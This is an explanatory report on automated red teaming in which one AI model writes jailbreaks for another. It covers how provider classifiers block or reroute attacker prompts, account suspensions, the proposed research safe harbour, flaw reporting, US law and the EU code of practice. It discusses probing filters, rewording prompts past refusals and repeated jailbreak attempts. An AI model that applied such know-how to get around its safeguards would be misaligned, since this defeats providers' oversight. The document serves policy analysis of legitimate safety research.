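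The cybersecurity filter is the most likely to do so. Anthropic's detailed list of what it aims to block includes "hacking, penetration testing, red teaming, and bug bounties". The surrounding text is about breaking into networks, gaining higher privileges and writing exploits, so "red teaming" there almost certainly means testing an organisation's computer security. But a classifier responds to the text it receives, and the instructions for an attacker model usually include words such as "red teaming", "bypass" and "target". Anthropic's help page also lists "attack tooling" among the blocked topics, which could describe the code for an automated jailbreak loop. Because of the safety margin, the filter blocks requests that don't look clearly safe, which will include many attacker prompts.

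The launch post says that the classifiers detect "jailbreak attempts", meaning attempts on Fable 5 itself. A draft jailbreak for another model may still look like one, especially when the conversation includes the target's earlier answers. The classifiers check everything that Fable 5 reads, including files and search results.

The harmful request the attacker wants answered also matters. If a test set includes malware, pathogens, fraud and harassment, the first two fall within the published areas. Anthropic lists fraud without malware as outside the cybersecurity classifiers' scope, though other safeguards may apply. The filters would then interfere with only some of the experiment's topics.

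The distillation and frontier development filters are less likely to affect this work. The distillation filter targets attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The short assessments in a loop like PAIR resemble the ordinary explanations that Anthropic says it allows on its Opus 5 models. Asking for the full reasoning behind each attack would be closer to what Anthropic blocks on those models. The frontier development filter covers work such as large-scale training infrastructure, so fine-tuning a small open attacker model should fall well outside it.

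Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are visible only across many requests. An attacker loop produces many closely related requests, so the company could notice it later even if the filters blocked none of them.

A small trial would answer much of this. The researcher could send a few dozen typical attacker prompts and record what happens to each, because the API usually reports whether a classifier or the model refused. Other Claude models have narrower filters. Opus 5, for example, falls back on some cybersecurity requests but not on biology or frontier development requests. Switching to it would avoid some blocks but might produce weaker attacks, since Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers succeed more often.

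### Experiments on a model that may reroute its answers

No study could have controlled for the original safeguard, because it was hidden and researchers would not have known which answers Anthropic had weakened. If the safeguard had covered writing jailbreaks, Fable 5 would have looked like a poor attacker in a comparison with an open model.

Visible filters leave a record, but researchers have to look for it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain what programs receive when a classifier blocks a request. By default, there is no fallback in the API. The service returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful request, so a careless loop could send an empty draft to the target and count it as a failed attack. If the researcher has turned on automatic fallback, the drafts may come from different models:

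| What happens | What the attacker loop receives | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the request and fallback is off | A refusal, sometimes after part of a draft | The stop reason, often with a category |
| A classifier blocks the request before any text and fallback is on | A draft by Opus 4.8 | The usage record; a streamed reply carries no marker |
| A classifier blocks the reply partway and fallback is on | A draft that Fable 5 began and Opus 4.8 finished | A marker at the switch, and the usage record |
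| An earlier turn in the conversation fell back | A draft by Opus 4.8 | Only the usage record is reliable |

Once a conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, it can stay there. In a loop like PAIR, a block in the first round could mean that Opus 4.8 writes all the later drafts in that conversation. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had not produced some of Pliny's examples. If that is right, even an experienced attacker can attribute results to the wrong model.

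Sorting the drafts by model solves only part of the problem, because the filters don't block at random. Suppose a team tests 50 harmful requests, and the filters reroute the 10 that involve malware or pathogens to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's drafts succeed on 20 of the other 40 requests, and Opus 4.8's succeed on 2 of the 10. The success rate is 44% for the mixture, 50% for Fable 5 on the requests it handled, and 40% if every rerouted request counts as a failure. If an uncensored open attacker succeeds on 23 of the 50, its 46% beats the mixture. But if only 17 of those successes are among the 40 requests Fable 5 handled, the open attacker's rate on them is 42.5%, below Fable 5's 50%.

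A comparison that includes the blocked requests shows what an ordinary customer can get from Fable 5. Comparing both models on the 40 requests shows which one writes better attacks, though not for malware or pathogens. Running Opus 4.8 on its own as a third attacker would show how much of the mixture's result came from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's published benchmarks have the same problem. As Interconnects pointed out, the public may not get the performance that the new model's scores show, because some prompts go to Opus 4.8.

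Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard in June, added a classifier in July and retrained another in August. It also began sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Identical code could therefore produce different attacks in June and September. Researchers can't control for this with the fields that Bricken and colleagues describe, which identify the model that answered but not the version of the classifier. Two laboratories may also get different results on the same day. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company considers "account trust signals" in its work to reduce mistaken blocks for its Opus 5 models, and a new university account may not have the same standing as an established one.

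A careful team can run all its attackers during the same period, record every block and save every draft. Others can then send the same drafts to the target and check the scores. They can't regenerate the drafts under the June filters, because Anthropic has replaced those filters, which ran only on its servers.

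## Account suspensions and the proposal for a research safe harbour

An account suspension stops all of a researcher's work through that account, including work unrelated to jailbreaks, whereas a filter blocks only individual requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of how suspensions affect people who test AI systems. Its 23 authors, mostly academics, include Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, who had introduced PAIR the year before. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

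### Suspensions at four companies

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (maker of the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (which sells an image generator) suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The paper describes one case openly, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. Southen tested Midjourney and reported, with Gary Marcus, that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten researchers who did this kind of work with suspension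 or legal action.

These cases show that suspensions happened at all four companies before March 2024, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues do not say how many suspensions there were, or how many researchers did similar work without trouble. They also give no reasons for the anonymous suspensions, so OpenAI, for example, may have suspended someone for writing jailbreaks, for sending too many automated requests or for something else. The case they describe in detail is about copyright and pictures, which is very different from using a language model to write attacks.

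The rest of their evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Researchers told them that losing an account can halt other projects that depend on it. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, and then stay within the same limits. Some might study milder attacks than they otherwise would, because they don't know how a company will react to offensive or dangerous ones. Others share results only with close contacts.

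The authors call this sample skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research, some of them for fear of legal trouble. The sample may understate how much the rules deter people. But researchers who had organised to ask for protection were presumably among those most bothered by the lack of it, which could make the problem look bigger than it was. The paper doesn't show which bias is larger.

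### How seven companies compared

Longpre and colleagues also reviewed the published policies of seven companies, which is firmer evidence because other people can check it. The table shows the five criteria that matter most to a researcher worried about account suspension. To get full marks on safe harbour, a company had to protect research on model flaws beyond traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access.

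| Company | Researcher access programme | Safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partial |
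| Cohere | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |

No company gets full marks for safe harbour, for giving reasons for suspensions, or for appeals. Anthropic and Meta protected security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. Cohere explicitly allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if the researcher reported the results, but it made no legal promise. OpenAI did not reply to the authors' email asking whether its usage policy had an exemption for research.

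Some of these judgements are rough. For instance, the text groups Google with companies that have bug bounties "and even safe harbors", but the table gives Google no safe harbour. The table is also out of date, since Anthropic now has an appeal form and Google's terms now provide for appeals.

### Why researchers tested Llama and ChatGPT

In the authors' experience, most red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. They attribute Llama's popularity to its downloadable weights, which let researchers attack a local copy without risk of losing an account. OpenAI's models were popular because they performed well, had an API and had a huge number of users. Many researchers were nervous about attacking them, but OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax".

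This observation is about the models under attack, so it doesn't quite answer whether company rules push researchers toward open models. The paper doesn't report anyone choosing an open model to *write* attacks because of a suspension or the fear of one. In 2023, Chao and Robey gave reasons for GPT-3.5's weak results as an attacker, but none involved accounts.

Fear of suspension may affect researchers' choice of attacker model more than their choice of target. A team that wants to know whether ChatGPT is safe has to test ChatGPT, and will accept some risk to do so. But it can usually replace its attacker model without changing the research question, so even a small risk to its account might make it switch.

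The risk of suspension is hard to separate from the other advantages of open models, several of which came up in the same discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Researchers often want to see a model's internal calculations and compare it with the version from before safety training. With closed systems, they also struggle to tell whether a separate filter, the model or the user interface stopped an answer. These considerations would favour Llama even if no company had ever suspended anyone. The popularity of OpenAI's models also shows that researchers will often work on a system whose terms forbid their research, as long as the company rarely enforces them.

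### The legal and technical safe harbours

The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy, which sets rules for finding and reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under US computer crime law and would not claim that the researcher had circumvented its technical protections. It would also waive any conflicting terms of service for that research only. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

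The legal safe harbour covers only civil claims, because a company can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. It doesn't pay the researcher's legal costs either. The March 2024 abstract used the phrase "indemnifying" research, which usually means covering someone's losses, but the commitments contain no such promise. The abstract of the version published that July uses "protecting" instead.

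Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research into its systems, and it would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. It would also run a research access programme with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. A summary of the proposal, written by several of its authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also lists rate limits among the measures the promise should cover. Rate limits matter a great deal to automated red teaming because an attacker loop can send thousands of requests.

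In return, researchers would test only systems the company has placed in scope, avoid disrupting services and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The two promises would remove two of the four barriers to using a closed model as an attacker. The waiver would lift the written rule, and the technical safe harbour would protect against account action. Refusals and filters would remain, so a researcher might still prefer an uncensored open model.

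### Approval in advance, and appeals

A company that promises not to suspend researchers needs some way to recognise them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted outsiders, such as universities, government bodies or civil society organisations, decide who qualifies. They propose a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which companies had already donated credits to researchers. Each partner would authorise its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to its API keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests. As a precedent, they cite research on Meta's social media data, in which the University of Michigan acted as intermediary.

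Delegation would mean that company staff no longer decide who gets access. The paper reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programmes, and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. It accepts that delegation would achieve little if companies chose only a few partners or left out critical organisations. A university might also hesitate to take responsibility for every prompt its students send, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

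Companies that won't share the decision could instead run a transparent appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, independent reviewers. An appendix combines registration and appeals in one procedure. Suppose a doctoral student wants to run a loop like PAIR on a closed model. She first registers her name, API key, university, fellow investigators, timeline and the forbidden topics she plans to cover, such as fraud and harassment. Some weeks later, the company's monitoring flags her account for producing hundreds of jailbreaks.

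The company then checks whether the researcher is in the register. If she isn't, it can suspend her. If she is, it checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged prompts match her stated topics and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. Prompts about nerve agents would fail the second check. If she passes all three and the company is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it has to contact her institution or supervisor and explain why. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed period such as 30 days. The company could also ask her department whether it stands by the work.

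The paper lists no institution for Southen, the only researcher whose suspension it describes in detail, so the requirement of a recognised institution might have excluded him from protection. He could perhaps have registered through one of the nonprofit organisations that the paper proposes to include, such as EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. But a scheme based on affiliation will tend to work best for people at well-known universities, who may already have the easiest access.

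### Attackers who pose as researchers

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply with an argument from the Knight Institute's earlier proposal for research on social media. Protection would depend on what people did, as judged afterwards, and not on who they were. Anyone who ignored the disclosure rules or broke the law would have no protection, so criminals would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers.

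Judging good faith after the fact works well for the legal safe harbour, because a lawsuit always comes after the conduct. A court can look at whether the person reported the flaw, kept it confidential and avoided harming anyone. A fraudster who used a jailbreak to write phishing messages would fail that test. Under the proposal, the company must not have the final say on good faith, since a researcher who had embarrassed it could then lose protection for that reason alone. A researcher might still have to pay to defend a lawsuit before a court agreed that she had acted in good faith, but that is a much smaller problem than having no defence.

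The argument is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because companies suspend accounts partly to prevent harm. An impostor seeking instructions for a weapon would already have them by the time anyone judged the conduct. The proposal concedes that telling researchers from malicious users is the difficult part, and that someone may have to review an exemption in advance or when a suspension occurs. That is why its procedure asks who the researcher is and where she works, questions that judging conduct afterwards was supposed to make unnecessary.

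If refusals and filters stay in place, an impostor would mainly gain more time to keep trying, because the company wouldn't suspend their account. An attack that works only 1% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 500 independent tries. The impostor would gain more if the company also loosened the model's safeguards for registered researchers.

Jailbreak writing may be one of the less dangerous uses to allow. Criminals can already download an uncensored model to write jailbreaks, so access to a closed model helps them only as far as it writes better ones. But they can take a jailbreak written with a registered account and use it on a different service, where the first company can't monitor it.

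Registration should at least reduce the number of cases that need close attention. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 1,000 accounts in a month for jailbreaking, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If the company suspends all 1,000, 98% of the suspensions are correct, but all 20 researchers are suspended. Suppose instead that 15 of the researchers have registered, and so have 5 abusers posing as researchers. Staff can review those 20 accounts closely and suspend the other 980. Even if all 5 impostors fool the reviewers, the company stops 975 of the 980 abusers, though it also suspends the 5 researchers who didn't register.

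These numbers are invented, and the 5 impostors could matter more than the other 975 abusers combined, because someone who forges a university affiliation is probably more determined than someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a web forum. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments and that the trade-offs need empirical study.

### OpenAI's change and the later proposals

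In late January 2024, before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors considered this the closest any company had come to what they wanted, though the scope remained unclear. For example, "academic" might exclude someone like Southen. The wording also fits badly with the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in OpenAI's more recent usage policies, because most academic safety research is unsolicited. If the 2024 wording still applies, researchers have to work out which document takes priority.

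An open letter supporting the proposal gathered more than 350 signatures. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Six of the original authors wrote the brief based on their review of the same seven companies, so it isn't independent confirmation that nothing had improved.

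The next proposal dealt more with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper by 34 authors, whose employers included Google and Microsoft. The paper proposed a standard report form on which researchers would state how to reproduce a flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. A new coordination centre would send these reports to every affected company, because a flaw in one model, such as vulnerability to a jailbreak, often exists in similar models too.

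The announcement repeats the call for a safe harbour. It says companies should refrain from legal action if there is *no evidence* that the researcher broke their rules for testing, so the researcher wouldn't have to prove good intentions first. Longpre and Appel also point out that terms against "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws. But their announcement describes the safe harbour only as protection from legal action and doesn't mention account suspensions.

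By 2026 some of the reporting system existed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for *FLARE-AI* (2026). Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or couldn't tell which channel applied to which flaw. Only 3 of the 12 channels allowed anonymous reports. They then built a tool that can send a single report to several companies and databases.

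Its findings matter for the safe harbour because the promises protect people who follow a company's disclosure rules. A researcher who doesn't know the right channel may post a jailbreak on social media and lose protection without meaning any harm. This could affect quite a few people, since the team writes that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in that period and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. These totals don't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to researchers.

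Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, about 4% of the appeals. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), also from Anthropic, reports 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025, with 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 bans overturned, or about 3%. The next edition, from January 2026, reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025.

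Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, which may be partly because Anthropic changed what it counts. In August 2025 its page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

Researchers can learn very little about their own risk from these figures, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. Most of the 11.4 million may be spam accounts or people in unsupported countries. The 42,000 successful appeals, equal to 0.4% of the bans, may understate the number of mistakes, because many people who lose an account wrongly may not appeal. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. In the invented example above, a company that suspended all 1,000 flagged accounts would have an error rate of only 2%, even though it had suspended every researcher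 in the group.

According to its help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across the entire account. If ten people share a laboratory's account, one student's attacker loop could exceed the threshold for all of them. If Anthropic puts a whole organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

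Anthropic's appeals process lacks much of what Longpre and colleagues asked for. The company's Safeguards team both designs the monitoring and reviews the appeals, so there is no independent reviewer. On its help page, Anthropic sets no deadline and warns that replies are currently slower than normal. The page doesn't mention research as a ground for appeal, although a researcher can presumably explain the project on the form.

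OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service and reverses the enforcement action if the appeal succeeds. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says that it "may" notify users of its reasons, but doesn't commit to doing so. The factors it weighs include legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It doesn't list a research purpose, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

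OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate data on enforcement and complaints in the European Union, as EU law requires. But according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so a suspension total would include people who kept their accounts. The EU data cover services including ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator but not the API, so even a complete breakdown by reason would miss most of the automated red teaming done with OpenAI's models.

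### When the attacker and target belong to different companies

Longpre and colleagues wrote about researchers who attack a company's own system. They cite PAIR, which uses one model to write jailbreaks for another, as an example of useful red teaming, but they don't discuss what the attacker model's owner should allow when the target belongs to someone else.

The technical safe harbour covers research "into our systems", which leaves a gap when a study uses one company's model to attack another's. If Claude writes jailbreaks that are tested on ChatGPT, OpenAI's promise would cover the attack on ChatGPT, but Anthropic's would cover the use of Claude only if the study is also research into Claude.

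Whether the proposed safe harbour would cover researchers who use Claude to write jailbreaks depends on what they are studying. Under the proposal, deliberately provoking any behaviour that a usage policy forbids counts as good-faith research. A study of how well Claude writes jailbreaks, or how often it agrees to, could therefore qualify as research into Claude. A team that uses Claude only as a tool for testing ChatGPT would have a much weaker claim, even if it sent Claude the same prompts.

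The scope rule causes another problem, because researchers may test only systems that the company has placed in scope, and Anthropic cannot place ChatGPT in scope. On a strict reading, a researcher who uses jailbreaks written by Claude to test ChatGPT loses Anthropic's protection, even if OpenAI allowed the test. Treating a system as in scope whenever its owner allows the test would easily fix this.

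The registration procedure could handle such a project with little change. The student in the earlier example could register with both companies, state that one model will write jailbreaks for the other, and list the same topics and dates on both forms. A university that approves researchers for several companies could do this for her. Each company would still have to accept the other's model as a legitimate part of the study. The company that owns the attacking model may see little benefit in agreeing, because the research would mostly help a competitor fix its product.

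The forms for reporting flaws to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept only flaws in the company's own systems, according to a 2026 survey by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues. A researcher who used Claude to write a jailbreak for ChatGPT would report it to OpenAI, and also to Anthropic if it worked on Claude. A useful report explains how to reproduce the flaw, so she may have to disclose that Claude wrote the attack. That could give Anthropic evidence that she broke its rule against circumventing other companies' guardrails. Anthropic's reporting channel and the FLARE-AI tool both accept anonymous reports, but she can't stay anonymous for long if she publishes the study under her own name.

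## Protection for outside testers in law and in public codes

A researcher who breaks a provider's terms could lose her account and be sued by the provider. In theory, prosecutors could also charge her with a crime. The protections against these legal risks depend partly on whose model she is studying. Two imaginary researchers, Ruth and Daniel, illustrate the difference. Ruth sends jailbreaks to ChatGPT to test its safety. Daniel uses Claude to write jailbreaks and then sends them to ChatGPT. Both act in good faith, but neither has asked any company for permission. OpenAI could object to both of them, and Anthropic could also object to Daniel.

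### Three possible legal claims

The simplest claim OpenAI could bring against Ruth is for breach of contract, because she accepted its terms when she opened her account. To recover much money, OpenAI would normally have to show a loss, which is hard if she paid for her requests and reported the flaws she found.

Two US federal statutes could make the same conduct more serious. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and injured companies can sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. For a chatbot, the copyrighted work would be the software behind it.

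An outside tester's legal risk depends largely on whether breaking a service's rules, or talking a model past its refusals, legally counts as breaking into a computer or bypassing a digital lock. If it doesn't, the company can only sue for breach of contract and close the account.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research by three conditions. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that class of devices or online services, or their users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if he calls it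 research.

Under the policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is also not enough for a federal charge, and neither is embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work. Prosecutors should concentrate on people who had no authorisation to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part of it that was closed to them, such as other users' email. A law firm's summary, Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), is slightly more cautious and says that the department will decline "most cases" that rest on exceeding contractual authorisation. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects the change to *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court decided that people don't exceed their authorised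 access merely by misusing information they were entitled to look up.

The part about terms of service probably protects Ruth. She logged in with her own account, typed into the normal text box, and broke only a rule about what she could type there. The part about good-faith research fits her less well, because a jailbreak that makes ChatGPT write a racist job advertisement is not clearly a security flaw. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three supporters of the 2024 safe harbour proposal, complained of the same gap between security research and AI safety research in their memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

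Daniel is in much the same position. At most he has broken Anthropic's terms, and he has not entered any closed part of its computers. He may even meet the definition of good-faith research, though he isn't looking for a flaw in Claude. The definition doesn't require the flaw to be in the computer he accesses, and the research can benefit the whole class of online services that computer belongs to, which presumably includes both Claude and ChatGPT. But the drafters probably didn't have attacker models in mind, so Daniel would be safer relying on the part about terms of service.

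Either of them would run a greater risk by opening a new account after a ban. A prosecutor could argue that a banned user has no authorisation at all, and the department still wants to pursue cases of that kind.

Federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime section before bringing CFAA charges. If the section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need her approval. But the policy is not a law, so a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress. The department now keeps the announcement in its archive, under a notice that the information may be outdated. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a legal analysis, warns researchers not to treat the policy as an assurance against liability, because it has no effect on civil claims under the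 CFAA. OpenAI could therefore sue Ruth under the CFAA even after prosecutors had decided not to charge her under it.

### The petition for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An exemption for security research already exists. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI models to study bias.

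His supporters wanted the exemption to also cover research into "trustworthiness", including discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful output. They included the bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an advocacy group) and a group of academics, among them Shayne Longpre, first author of the safe harbour paper. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. An association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed the request. They argued that it was too broad and that contracts, not technical locks, were restricting the researchers.

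Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. She still recommended denying the exemption because she thought section 1201 was not what prevented the research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains her reasoning on each of the three obstacles the researchers had named.

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access to a work, so hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
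- **Rate limits.** A limit on the number of requests tells users to wait and does not require them to supply anything to get in. A program that slows down when it reaches the limit is complying with it.
- **Refusals and filters.** These don't lock anything either, since a "near infinite variety" of ordinary prompts gets through. A jailbreak is one more prompt, which the system processes in the same way as the others. The nearest thing to picking a lock was an attack that adds a string of random-looking characters to a request, and Perlmutter doubted that even this would count.

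On her reading, neither Ruth nor Daniel violates section 1201. It does not matter whether a person or Claude wrote the jailbreaks they send to ChatGPT. Daniel's instructions to Claude are also just prompts, even if he has to reword them to get past a refusal.

The Copyright Office has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, and the two disagreed about jailbreaks. NTIA supported an exemption, and it thought that a researcher would circumvent a technical measure by using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model has learned not to reveal. In the earlier example, a tester who got the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer would have little to fear, but the agencies disagree about a tester who got it to recite its instructions word for word.

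The Library of Congress followed the Register's recommendation and left the exemption out of the final rule, as Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reported. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a supporter of the exemption, called the Register's reasons "actually good news" in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Perlmutter also warned that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

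A company could still bring a claim, because the Register's advice is not a court ruling. She wrote that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply but described the evidence as thin at several points, and a judge who saw a different attack might decide otherwise. The next round is due in 2027, and she invited researchers to return with evidence. But she had "significant reservations" about an exemption for work on servers that researchers have no legal right to use, partly because large numbers of AI requests cost the owner money.

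### What the rulemaking revealed about suspensions

The petition also produced some of the better evidence on whether companies' rules change what researchers study, because the Office examined the examples one by one. The clearest example is MasterKey, a study of jailbreaks on several chatbots. MasterKey left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiments. The paper explains that Ernie worked best in Chinese and that repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension, which ruled out long trials. MasterKey later tested Ernie but kept the test small because of the rate limit and the risk of suspension.

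One team reported in print that it changed its experiment because of account enforcement, but it was using Ernie as a target for jailbreaks, not to write them. It also tested its jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, and reported no trouble.

Perlmutter was less impressed by the case of Reid Southen, an artist who opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him and finished his project. The article about it did not mention any substantial cost. She pointed out that the safe harbour paper cited nothing to support its estimate of his costs and did not compare them with a normal research budget. She also gave little weight to general statements that section 1201 deters researchers, since nobody had named a project abandoned because of it. Abandoned projects rarely leave a record, but the petitioners had the burden of proof. NTIA, by contrast, believed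 the academics who described this deterrent effect.

Longpre and colleagues pointed out that attacking a downloaded Llama model puts no account at risk. The Register took this as evidence that research on open models needed no exemption. She concluded that researchers' difficulties on closed platforms come from the owner's control and would continue regardless of copyright law. Her conclusion supports the view that providers' rules and enforcement are the real barrier, and it means that changing this statute would not remove that barrier.

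### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals directly with outside testers. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter applies to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as making serious cyberattacks much easier.

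Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. The evaluators get the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety measures. That last version could be a "helpful-only" model, which the company has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. A company doesn't have to give this access if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or one that was on the market before the code.

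Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. The glossary doesn't define technical retaliation, but suspending an account is the obvious example. The promise depends on five conditions. Evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
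- deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

Under its procedure, the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of the findings. It can take longer if publication would materially increase the systemic risk, and it might well argue this about a jailbreak that still works. The 2024 safe harbour proposal allowed for 90 days in most cases.

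As written, this comes close to the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but for a smaller group of people. The promise protects "the" independent external evaluators, which most naturally means those the company has accepted. Companies must publish their selection criteria, but they write the criteria and choose the evaluators. If Ruth applies to OpenAI and is accepted, OpenAI should not suspend her for jailbreaking ChatGPT or sue her for publishing. If she starts without applying, the promise probably doesn't cover her. She must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on OpenAI, which could be a problem for a laboratory that relies on OpenAI's money.

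The promise covers testing for systemic risks, which clearly includes testing jailbreaks, because the code requires companies to check how well their safeguards resist them. It might not cover a study of whether users can get ChatGPT to insult people.

OpenAI's promise could cover Daniel's attacks on ChatGPT if OpenAI accepted him as an evaluator. Anthropic's promise covers only tests of Claude, the same gap as in the 2024 proposal, so Daniel would have to present his project as a study of the systemic risk from Claude's skill at writing jailbreaks. If Anthropic agreed, he might get a version of Claude with few or no refusals, which is as close as a closed model comes to an uncensored open one. But Anthropic would then be giving him its least restricted model for attacks on a competitor, and it could easily prefer another applicant.

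### Who has signed, and what the Commission has done

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed in 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere are on the list, while Meta, Inflection and Midjourney are not.

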